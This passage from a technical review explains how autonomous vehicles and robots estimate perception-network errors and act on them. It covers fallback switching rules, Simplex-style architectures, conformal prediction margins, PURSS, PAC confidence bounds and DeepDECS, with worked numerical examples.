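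Using earlier frames also helps meta-classification, though less clearly. Rottmann and colleagues tracked segments through the KITTI videos and gave the second model the measurements from up to ten previous frames. The AUROC rose by 5 percentage points over a linear model that used single frames, but the team had also switched to gradient boosting, a more flexible type of model. Gradient boosting gained little from longer series, partly because it overfitted the small number of labelled images. A simple neural network did improve with longer series, but its best AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.4% against 88.7%.

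## When should a vehicle stop relying on its perception network?

An estimate of the error probability makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle acts on it. The most drastic response is to stop using the perception output and switch to a fallback. Engineers have to decide how likely an error must be to justify the switch, and make sure the fallback is safe at that moment.

### Two paths and a switch

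In their 2021 white paper, Henne and colleagues divide the perception system into two paths. The *high-performance path* uses neural networks and outputs uncertainty estimates along with its results. The *safety path* uses classical methods that do not learn from data. It provides only enough perception for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop on the hard shoulder of a motorway. A third component, the *dependability manager*, selects which path the vehicle uses, based on the uncertainty estimates and other signals.

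Suppose a car with such a system is driving at 50 km/h at dusk, and its detection network mislabels a pedestrian as a "static object" with 67% confidence. The members of an ensemble disagree about the label, but the OOD detector raises no alarm because the street looks ordinary. The safety path groups neighbouring points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and reports an unclassified object 30 metres ahead. The manager combines these signals into an error probability of, say, 4%. If this is above the manager's limit, the planner receives the unclassified object instead of the label, and the car brakes. Otherwise, the car treats the pedestrian as something that will not move and drives on.

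The design resembles the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) explains that the classical monitor switches when the next action could lead to a state from which the safe controller can't guarantee safety. This check requires knowledge of the vehicle's situation, which a perception error takes away. A car that has mistaken a pedestrian for a static object may calculate that its next action is safe. The dependability manager therefore has to work with the probability that the perception output is wrong. In their 2020 benchmark, Henne and colleagues point out that such a supervisor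 is possible only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable enough.

### A switching rule based on costs

The white paper presents the two paths as a concept and doesn't specify how unreliable the networks must seem before the manager switches paths. It mentions a related idea from machine learning, in which a model may reject an input for a fixed penalty instead of risking a larger one for a wrong prediction. A vehicle can use the same comparison to decide when to switch.

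Let $p$ be the probability that the current output is wrong, $L$ the average loss when the vehicle acts on a wrong output, and $F$ the cost of a fallback. $L$ takes into account that many wrong outputs do no harm. $F$ includes delay, discomfort and the risk of a rear-end collision. If the vehicle keeps using the output, the expected cost is $pL$. If it switches, it pays $F$ whether or not the output was wrong. Switching is cheaper when

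$$pL>F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F}{L}.$$

With $L=1000$ and $F=10$, the vehicle should switch when the error probability exceeds 1%.

Now suppose that the network is wrong on 0.1% of frames, and that the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the wrong frames and 5% of the correct ones. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are wrong and 80 of these trigger an alarm. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 correct frames. The error probability after an alarm is

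$$p=\frac{80}{80+4995}\approx 1.6\%.$$

The probability of an error after an alarm is above the 1% threshold, so the vehicle should switch to the fallback even though about 98 of every 100 alarms are false. The monitor reduces the total loss from 100,000 for the 100 errors to 70,750, of which 20,000 comes from the 20 missed errors and 50,750 from the 5,075 fallbacks. Staying in the fallback on every frame would bring the loss to 1,000,000. When there is no alarm, the error probability is only 0.02%, so the vehicle should keep relying on the network.

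The result also depends on how often the network is wrong. If fog raises its error rate to 1% and the monitor works as well as before, the network has a 14% chance of being wrong when an alarm sounds. If developers improve the network until it is wrong on only 0.01% of frames, that chance falls to 0.16%, and the vehicle should ignore the alarm. For alarms to stay useful as the network improves, the monitor must raise fewer false ones.

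The rule also requires a calibrated $p$. An overconfident network may output an error probability of 0.5% when the true probability is 2%, and the vehicle would drive on when it should switch. Using an upper bound, such as an uncertainty wrapper's, avoids this mistake but leads to more fallbacks. A prediction with the traffic-sign wrapper's bound of 0.72% would be accepted under a limit of 1% but not under a limit of 0.1%.

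### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback cost of 10 might suit brief braking on an empty street. Stopping in a busy motorway lane has a higher cost because following traffic may hit the car, and a drone can't hover if it needs the failed camera to hold its position. The table repeats the example, changing only the fallback cost.

| Fallback cost $F$ | Switch if $p$ exceeds | Total cost if every alarm triggers the fallback | Highest false-alarm rate at which switching pays |
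|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 30,150 | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 70,750 | 7.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 121,500 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 527,500 | 0.7% |

Without a monitor the total is 100,000, so ignoring the alarm is better at $F=20$, even though the alarm catches 80% of errors. The break-even point is about $F=16$. A monitor that improves safety on a quiet street can thus make a motorway journey more dangerous. The manager therefore needs data on the vehicle's location and the fallbacks available there. It can also select a less disruptive response, such as slowing down slightly, which is worthwhile at a much lower error probability than a stop.

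### Errors that do not affect the planned path

The rule uses one average loss for all errors, although overlooking a parked vehicle in the car's lane may be fatal and overlooking one in a side street does no harm. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* that perception failures are too frequent for a car to start a safety manoeuvre after each one. They propose starting one only if the failure makes the planned path substantially riskier.

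The method starts after another component detects a failure and identifies its type. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle that the camera network missed, and the car's perception output follows the camera. The system builds a second, plausible version of the scene that includes the obstacle. A prediction network then generates many possible futures for each version, assuming the car follows its current plan. Each future gets a risk score, which is high if, for example, another vehicle is close and approaching fast.

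Let $A$ be the risk cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the plausible scene. The *relative scenario risk* is

$$R=\Pr(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta).$$

The limit $\theta$ is set so that, for instance, 99% of the futures in the perceived scene stay at or below it. $R$ is the probability that the plausible scene is riskier than this limit when the perceived scene is not. Because the limit comes from the perceived scene, it adapts to the traffic. If a correctly detected car cuts in, both scenes are risky, so a small error about a distant cyclist does not trigger an alarm.

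The system can sample futures for each scene, but the samples don't show how the two costs depend on each other. It therefore calculates the lowest value of $R$ compatible with the samples. Leaving aside sampling error, this value is $1-s/0.99$, where $s$ is the share of futures in the plausible scene that stay within the limit (if $s$ is at most 0.99). The car raises an alarm if the value exceeds 90%. If only 5% of the futures stay within the limit, the value is 95% and the alarm sounds. If half of them do, it is 49% and there is no alarm. The 90% threshold is a design choice that isn't derived from the consequences of braking and crashing, and a rule that weighed those consequences might require braking much earlier. Antonante and colleagues leave tuning such parameters to future work.

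The evaluation used 100 hand-designed scenarios based on nuPlan, a collection of driving data with a simulator. The perception failures included missed obstacles, non-existent obstacles, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights, and 24 of the 100 led to a collision. The method raised an alarm in 22 of these 24 scenarios and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.86. The better of two alternatives, which raises an alarm when the probability of a collision passes a threshold, also caught 22 collisions but raised false alarms in about 57 harmless scenarios, so its F1 score was 0.43. The new method's first alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, but half of the warnings came at most about 3 seconds before.

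These results are probably better than a complete system would achieve. In the experiments, the method received the correct failure as an input, and the plausible scene was the true scene with some added noise. On the road, a detector would have to find the failure first, and at least one part of the perception system would have to be right about the scene, because if camera, radar and lidar all miss a pedestrian, no plausible scene will contain one.

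Risk estimation replaces the average $L$ with a value for the current situation. If $L$ falls from 1000 to 100 because the mislabelled pedestrian is walking away from the road, the switching limit rises from 1% to 10%.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

A correct alarm is of little use if the vehicle can no longer carry out its fallback safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. Landing is dangerous if the failure happens above a busy road.

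Their solution builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a computer plans the next few seconds, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans each time. The normal plan uses the perception output. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the perception network, such as the drone's speed and orientation. It must end in a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network. For the drone, these are the states in which it has landed away from the road. Two of the conditions are

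$$u_t=u_t^F,\qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal{X}_R .$$

The first constraint makes the next control command the same in the normal plan, $u_t$, and in the fallback plan, $u_t^F$. The second requires $\mathcal{R}_{T+1}$, the set of all states the vehicle might reach after $T+1$ steps of the fallback plan given wind and the usual small perception errors, to lie within the recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$. The vehicle therefore never takes a step that rules out the fallback. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle carries out the fallback plan it computed before the failure.

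In a simulation with a road to cross, the drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach, then slowed down and crossed once it had found a plan that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed crash-landed in the road area. Keeping a fallback within reach sometimes forces the vehicle to move more slowly or take a different path, even when no alarm occurs.

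The drone simulations used a perfect monitor. For a more realistic one, Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a network to estimate its position and heading from camera images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The monitor read the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The team chose the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recorded failures to limit the rate of missed ones. Over a whole run, the probability of missing a perception failure is at most

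$$\delta+\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance that the engineers choose and $N$ is the number of calibration runs that contained a failure. To limit the probability to 5% without an alarm on every frame, they need at least 20 such runs. For 0.1%, they need at least 1,000. The limit holds only if the conditions in operation match those during calibration.

After 100 calibration runs, the team tested various thresholds on 900 new runs, and the rate of missed failures stayed within the limit. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Of the runs in which the aircraft braked, more than 80% would otherwise have ended in failure. This is far better than the 2% of correct alarms in the cost example, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the simulation included bad weather that severely degraded the network and the 80% is a share of whole runs instead of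 frames. The simulation also treated a stopped aircraft as safe, which leaves out the risk from other traffic.

### The delay between error and reaction

The cost rule assumes that a fallback always prevents the loss. If a late fallback prevents only a share $s$ of it on average, the switching limit rises to $F/(sL)$. In the example, if late braking prevents only half of the loss, the limit is 2% and the alarm no longer justifies a stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 69 metres during SafeML's five-second window.

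More careful monitors tend to be slower, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast monitor with a slower one. The fast monitor checks 20 times per second whether the scene resembles earlier normal operation. If it does not, a large language model receives a description of the scene, judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and selects a fallback. This second step can catch dangers that don't involve a perception error. For example, an air taxi may locate its landing pad with high confidence even though the building below is on fire.

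The vehicle has to remain safe while it waits for the language model's answer. The planner computes one path to each possible fallback and keeps the paths identical from the start until the longest expected wait is over, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. The drone can follow this shared path while keeping every fallback available, and it slowed down and descended as it did so. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the fallback that the language model selected. It did so in only 23% of cases with the 2023 method, which ignores the waiting time, and in 15% when it started planning a fallback only after the danger was confirmed.

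The allowance must cover the response time of the model the vehicle uses. In the team's measurements, GPT-4, then a leading model, took 19 seconds on average when it was queried over the internet and reasoned step by step. In a text-based test, it called for a fallback on 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. A smaller model might answer faster but judge less accurately, so the choice of model affects both the delay and the error probability.

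### Switching back and forth

The cost example counts each frame as a separate decision. At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an alarm about every two seconds. If each alarm started a five-second fallback and alarms occurred independently, the car would spend 92% of its time in the fallback.

To reduce false alarms, engineers can require alarms on three frames in a row. If frames were independent, this would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.0125%, or about one false alarm in 14 minutes. The monitor would catch only 51% of errors that last for three frames, and the alarm would come 0.2 seconds later. The actual reduction in false alarms is smaller because a single cause, such as low sun, can trigger them on many consecutive frames.

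The vehicle also needs a rule for ending the fallback. If it returns to the perception network as soon as the error probability falls below the limit, it will alternate between braking and accelerating when the probability fluctuates around that limit. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns to the high-performance controller only when the system is safe and stable. An engineer could do something similar by adding a second, lower limit. For example, the vehicle could switch to the fallback when the probability rises above 1% and return only after it has stayed below 0.2% for several seconds.

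Researchers have paid less attention to switching back to the network than to switching away from it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* noted in 2019 that there were no established guidelines for switching back. The 2023 method by Sinha and colleagues does not let the vehicle switch back after it detects a failure, so a single false alarm ends the mission. The 2024 method does if the language model judges the anomaly harmless.

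Switching between controllers can be abrupt even when it is justified. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands and changes the weights gradually. Trapp (2025) proposes that the safety layer output an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no alarm, so that the high-performance controller can adapt its driving before the safety layer has to intervene.

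### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation from Clausthal University of Technology. Like the Fraunhofer concept, it has two paths, one with neural networks and one without, and a switch between them. The path without neural networks groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

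Two monitors check the networks. The *function monitor* compares the objects that different networks report, such as a camera network and a lidar network. It considers only objects inside a *safe zone* around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. This excludes errors that don't affect the planned path and is simpler than estimating risk. If the networks disagree, the system excludes the outputs that differ from the majority. The *anomaly monitor* is an OOD detector that runs on the camera image. Its alarm is meant to switch the car to the processing path without neural networks, where the car can continue with restrictions or stop. If the car cannot resolve a problem, a remote operator takes over, and the car regains control only after the operator confirms that it is safe.

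The team equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar and tested each monitor in a car park. To test the function monitor, they placed a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Two networks were too few for a majority vote on which was right, but stopping was sensible either way because the box was a real obstacle.

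In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The test did not show whether the retrained network would recognise other people lying in other places.

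Aslam and colleagues describe this first evaluation as qualitative. They report no rates of missed errors or false alarms, which an engineer would need to calculate how likely an error is after an alarm. In both tests the response was an emergency stop, and they have not yet validated the automatic switch to the path without neural networks. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

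## How can a planner use uncertainty without switching to a fallback?

A planner that receives uncertainty with the perception output can slow down gradually, just as a driver who can't tell whether a distant car is moving or parked usually eases off the accelerator and looks again. It needs the uncertainty in a form it can calculate with, such as a set of possible scenes, a margin in metres or a probability of collision.

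### Planning for every plausible scene

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), the driving-rules proposal that shared the best-paper award at SafeAI, extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a set of formal rules that rule out collisions if every road user follows them and perception is perfect. One rule sets the smallest safe distance to the vehicle ahead. In simplified form, it is

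$$d=v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The first term is the distance the car covers at speed $v$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and the second is its braking distance at deceleration $b$. The third is the distance the vehicle ahead covers if it brakes as hard as it can, from speed $v_f$ at deceleration $b_f$.

Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, explains how PURSS drops the assumption of perfect perception. Instead of one description of the scene, the planner receives a set $S$ of all the descriptions that are credible at a chosen confidence level. An uncertain speed becomes an interval, and an uncertain class becomes a broader class that covers the candidates. The planner may then choose only actions that are safe in every scene $s$ in the set:

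$$\mathrm{Safe}(S)=\bigcap_{s\in S}\mathrm{Safe}(s)$$

For example, take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of one second. It brakes at 6 m/s², and a vehicle ahead could brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Perception output for the object ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Vehicle at 15 m/s | 39 m |
| Vehicle at 13 to 17 m/s | 43 m |
| Vehicle or stationary object | 53 m |

If the measured gap is between 44 and 46 metres, the planner has to assume 44. The car can keep its speed in the first two cases. In the third it has to slow down, but only to 64 km/h for now. If the object is indeed stationary, the car must keep slowing as the gap shrinks, but it can speed up again if the object turns out to be a moving vehicle.

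Under this rule, some perception errors don't change the set of safe actions. For example, the set may be the same if the perception system classifies a pedestrian as standing still when she is moving at 0.1 m/s.

The confidence level can also depend on how serious an error would be. In Czarnecki's example, the car must recognise whether anything obstructs its lane with an error probability of 10⁻⁹, at all times within its ODD. It needs to tell a vehicle from a stationary object only 90% of the time, with an error probability of 10⁻⁴. When it cannot make this distinction, it treats the object as an obstruction of unknown kind, which delays the car without making it less safe.

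Engineers would need about three billion independent test cases without an error to demonstrate an error probability of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, though it could help a car reduce risks further ahead. He also considered OOD detection far from useful in practice. This is a problem for PURSS because its set of scenes may not contain the true one if an object is of an unknown kind. Even with perfect perception, a car that follows RSS drives more cautiously than humans do, for instance when it has to negotiate its way into a lane.

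PURSS treats every scene in the set alike, however improbable. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) also uses the probabilities. It sets the safety distance so that the probability of the car needing more is no higher than a chosen risk limit. If the object in the example has a 0.1% chance of being stationary, a risk limit of 1% allows the car to keep a distance of 43 metres, whereas a limit of 0.01% requires 53. In the paper's simulations of motorway merging, a stricter limit made driving safer but reduced performance.

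*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that plan with symbolic descriptions of their surroundings. An engineer chooses how much of the total probability the set of descriptions must cover. The paper advises treating this number as an adjustable risk budget rather than a guarantee that the plan will succeed, because the set can misrepresent the true uncertainty if the perception network is poorly calibrated.

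### Confidence with a statistical guarantee

Engineers must be able to justify the probabilities they use for sets and risk limits. In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) replace each confidence value with an interval that contains the true accuracy with high probability. They sort labelled calibration images into $K$ bins by the network's confidence and count the correct outputs in each bin. They use each count to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard interval for an unknown success rate, valid for any number of trials.

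The interval contains every success rate under which the observed count would not be too improbable. If all $n$ outputs in a bin are correct, its lower end is

$$\underline c=\left(\frac{\delta}{2K}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability that any of the $K$ intervals is wrong. With 20 bins and $\delta=1\%$, a bin with 100 correct outputs out of 100 gets an interval from 92% to 100%. With 1,000 out of 1,000, the interval starts at 99.2%. A method that used only the average would state 100% in both cases.

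To carry the bound into planning, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict from a camera image whether a robot could still stop safely. The robot follows its normal driving policy until the predicted danger reaches a threshold $\gamma$, and then it stops. The team chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\bar r\,(1-\underline c)\le\xi .$$

Here $\bar r$ is an upper bound on the share of runs that would become unsafe without the second network, $\underline c$ is a lower bound on the share of those runs in which the network detects the danger, and $\xi$ is the permitted share of unsafe runs. If the policy alone would be unsafe in 70% of runs and $\xi$ is 10%, the network must detect the danger in at least 86% of those runs. If the policy alone would be unsafe in only 20% of runs, detecting the danger in half of them is enough.

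In an indoor robot simulator, the policy was safe in only about 30% of runs. With 20,000 calibration runs, the method kept the robot within the 10% limit, but the robot reached its goal less often. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did not meet the limit. Using the average instead of the bound worked about as well in this test but gave no guarantee.

The robot's response is still a full stop, as with the switch between two paths. Park and colleagues also tested a more gradual response, spending more computation on doubtful images. A fast classifier handles the images it is confident about and passes the others to a slower, more accurate one. The slow classifier alone was wrong on 22.3% of ImageNet images, and the team allowed the pair up to two percentage points more, or 24.3%. With the bound, the pair was wrong on 23.3% and needed about a third fewer arithmetic operations. With bin averages, it was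 faster but wrong on 24.5%, slightly above the limit.

Both guarantees apply only if the images seen in operation come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Park and colleagues exclude changed conditions and adversarial inputs.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Sinha and colleagues used to set an alarm threshold, can also turn recorded errors into a margin around a detected object. It works with any detector and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Engineers run the detector on $n$ labelled calibration objects and give each box a score, for example how far the true object extends beyond the box on its worst side. They sort the scores and use the one at position

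$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin on every side of new boxes, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of objects that still extend beyond the enlarged box.

Suppose 19 calibration objects have errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24, 27, 31, 38 and 75 centimetres. For $\alpha=10\%$, $k$ is 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 38 cm. If the new object is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 objects is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest, and so within the margin.

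For 95%, the margin rises to 75 cm. For 99%, the formula requires the 20th score, but there are only 19. That level needs at least 99 calibration objects.

A wider margin leaves less room to drive. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide approaches a 2.8 metre gap between two parked vehicles. A 38 cm margin around each parked vehicle leaves 2.04 metres, so the car can pass slowly. A 75 cm margin leaves 1.3 metres, so the planner must find another route or wait. Engineers can adapt the margin to each object by dividing each calibration error by the detector's estimate of spatial uncertainty. This gives a factor by which the estimate for each new box is multiplied. If the factor is 2.5, a box with an estimated uncertainty of 10 cm gets a 25 cm margin, and one with 40 cm gets a 1 metre margin. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) is one of several works on such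 adaptive margins.

The 90% applies to a single object. On a street with ten objects whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten enlarged boxes contain their objects is 35%. Like meta-classification, a margin does not help when the detector has missed a pedestrian.

An OOD input breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the calibration objects come from clear days and fog doubles every error, the 38 cm margin covers only the objects whose original error was at most 19 cm. In the example, that is 13 of the 19 objects, or 68% instead of 90%. The planner can't detect this drop from the calculation, so it needs a separate signal, such as a batch test for changed conditions.

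Researchers now use these margins in several parts of planning. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges detected obstacle regions and passes them to a controller that keeps the robot outside them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites several projects that put conformal regions around the predicted movements of other road users or robots.

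*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with the principle behind PURSS. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A *shield*, a component that blocks unsafe actions, allows the aircraft to steer left, right or straight ahead only if the action is acceptable for every position in the set. In the case study, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe position than with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

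Small risks add up over a journey, though. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, even with perfect perception, a shield that permits a risk of $\lambda$ per action limits the risk over $n$ steps only to

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1\%$ this is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. The proof also assumes that the aircraft never reaches a state in which the shield blocks every action. When perception is uncertain, this can happen because one possible position requires steering left and another requires steering right. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control at that point, so a vehicle that plans with sets still needs a fallback. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) partly remedies this by adjusting the parameters of an action until it is safe in all the states the controller can't tell apart.

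Exchangeability can fail in this setting even when every input is familiar. The shield's choices determine where the aircraft goes and therefore which images its camera records. Calibration images from flights or taxi runs without the shield may show a different mix of positions from those seen with the shield.

### Error rates for each verdict of the monitor

A runtime monitor's verdict can be useful even when it isn't reliable enough to trigger a fallback. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that measures how often the network is wrong after each verdict and computes a suitable response for each case.

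The demonstration uses a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to continue or wait. One monitor accepts predictions whose confidence is at least 0.8 after temperature scaling. It accepted 59% of the predictions on 49,000 test cases. When the robots were not on a collision course, the network was right in 95% of the cases the monitor accepted but only 50% of those it rejected.

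The following table combines the team's counts with the assumption in their model that one encounter in four is on a collision course.

| Network's prediction | Monitor's verdict | Share of encounters | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Accepted | 12% | 82% |
| Collision | Not accepted | 27% | 46% |
| No collision | Accepted | 44% | 1.8% |
| No collision | Not accepted | 16% | 9.6% |

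The monitor lets the controller treat a doubtful clear-path prediction differently from a confident one. Without it, the controller would have only two collision probabilities, 57% after a predicted collision and 3.9% after a predicted clear path. In a simplified version of the model, another robot is present 80% of the time, and each wait leads to a new encounter. If the robot waits only when the network predicts a collision, it collides at 2.8% of waypoints and waits an average of 0.46 times per waypoint. If it also waits after every doubtful clear-path prediction, it collides at 1.2% of waypoints but waits 0.81 times. If it waits after only half of those doubtful predictions, it collides at 2.0% and waits 0.62 times.

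DeepDECS searches for the best of these compromises automatically. It puts the measured error rates into a Markov chain, a model that lists the system's possible states and the probability of moving from one to another. It then tries different probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and verdict. For each set of waiting probabilities, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected journey time and the chance of a collision-free journey. DeepDECS discards the sets that give less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey and keeps those that no other set beats on both measures.

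For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. These controllers did not perform as the model predicted, and only two of the supposedly best ones met the 90% requirement. In a second application, where a car monitored its driver's attention and chose which alerts to give, none of the controllers designed without error rates met the limits on both risk and nuisance. Adding one monitor to DeepDECS clearly improved the available trade-offs in both applications, while adding a second improved them only slightly. The monitors took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop.

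They also prove that an additional monitor can never make the best available controller worse. Under the "either" rule, a poor monitor adds false alarms, but DeepDECS can learn to ignore a monitor whose verdicts are random and to reverse the verdicts of one that is consistently wrong. The proof assumes that the error rates are exact, but each additional monitor divides the test data into twice as many groups, which makes the measured rates less certain. DeepDECS uses these rates directly, without bounds like those Park and colleagues calculate.

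The method's guarantee applies to the model, and it holds on the road only to the extent that the test data represent the ODD. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and later used in snow. Fan and Lin (2025) show how large the effect can be in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*. In their version of the robot example, the calculated chance of avoiding a collision was 93.5%. After the inputs changed, the network missed 92% of collision courses, and the chance fell to 78.8%.

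The system keeps measuring the network's accuracy as the robot runs. When accuracy over the latest 1,000 cases falls below 90%, the system retrains the network, measures its error rates again and computes a new controller, while a duplicate network keeps the robot running. In two simulated experiments, this kept the average chance of avoiding a collision at 90.5% and 91.3%, compared with 78.6% and 82.5% without repair. Random guessing did better than the outdated network, at 81.2% and 84.1%. The repaired system was hardly slower than the outdated one, but the approach works only if the robot survives the errors that trigger the repair and later finds out which predictions were wrong.

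*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures a separate error rate for each environmental condition. Its taxiing network performed very differently in bright and dark conditions, which a single average would hide. Separate error rates help with conditions that the developers foresaw and have data for.

### Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

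The methods so far assume that conditions during operation resemble those during calibration. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) address unfamiliar images directly in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They want a robot to ignore harmless changes, such as a black ceiling where the training buildings had white ones, but to become more cautious when it sees an unfamiliar obstacle.

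Their method uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The developers train it only on familiar images. The robot then processes a new image $x^*$ in three steps:

1. The autoencoder compresses $x^*$, and the system draws several codes from the resulting distribution.
2. The autoencoder turns each code into an image $x_i$ that resembles the training images.
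3. A collision network with randomly drawn weights $w_i$, for instance one member of an ensemble, predicts from each $x_i$ and the planned actions $A$ when the robot would collide.

Averaging over $N$ such samples gives the distribution of the time to collision, $y$:

$$p(y\mid x^*,A)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(y\mid x_i,A,w_i)$$

If only the ceiling is unusual, the translated images may differ in colour but lead to similar predictions. If the autoencoder cannot tell whether an object is a wall or a doorway, some translations will show one and some the other, and the predictions will diverge. The robot asks a human for help when

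$$\mu-\beta\sigma<2\text{ seconds},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean predicted time to collision, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ a setting for caution. With a mean of 4 seconds and $\beta=2$, the robot drives on if $\sigma$ is 0.5 seconds but asks for help if it is 1.5.

The team trained the system on recordings of a small remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 recorded motions from another building. The table shows the percentage of crashes that each method would have prevented if it let the car drive autonomously 50%, 80% or 90% of the time.

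| Method | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection alone | 23.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Single collision network | 85.3 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network with translation | 87.5 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translation | 91.4 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

OOD detection alone, which measured how improbable the image was under the autoencoder, did worse than requesting help at random. A car that requested help at random half of the time would avert about half of the crashes. Adding this OOD score to the single network's rule reduced the crashes averted at 80% autonomy from 64.9% to 35.5%. Unusual images were evidently a poor indicator of crash risk in this building.

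Translation usually helped, but only by about one or two percentage points for the single network and the ensemble. It made the ensemble slightly worse at 90% autonomy. Using an ensemble instead of a single network helped more. The evaluation assumed that a human asked for help always prevents the crash.

The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images share the same underlying factors, such as the positions of walls and obstacles. An object with no familiar counterpart violates this assumption, and the autoencoder could in principle translate it into empty floor. In a simulation with traffic cones absent from training, however, the uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. McAllister and colleagues state that they have no theoretical guarantee, and in 2018 they knew of no other method that had one for neural networks and unfamiliar images.

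### What each guarantee covers and costs

The five approaches offer different kinds of assurance, and all of them reduce speed or progress when uncertainty is high.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURSS | Chosen actions are safe in every scene in the set | The set contains the true scene | Larger distances, lower speed |
| Park and colleagues | The share of unsafe runs stays within a limit, with a stated confidence | Calibration and operation share one distribution | The robot stops before its goal |
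| Conformal margin | The enlarged box contains the object with a chosen probability | Exchangeable data, and a detector that has found the object | Less free space, detours |
| DeepDECS | The controller meets its requirements in the model | The model is right and the test data represent the ODD | More waiting |
| Translation into familiar images | None | Unfamiliar images share the factors of familiar ones | More requests for help |

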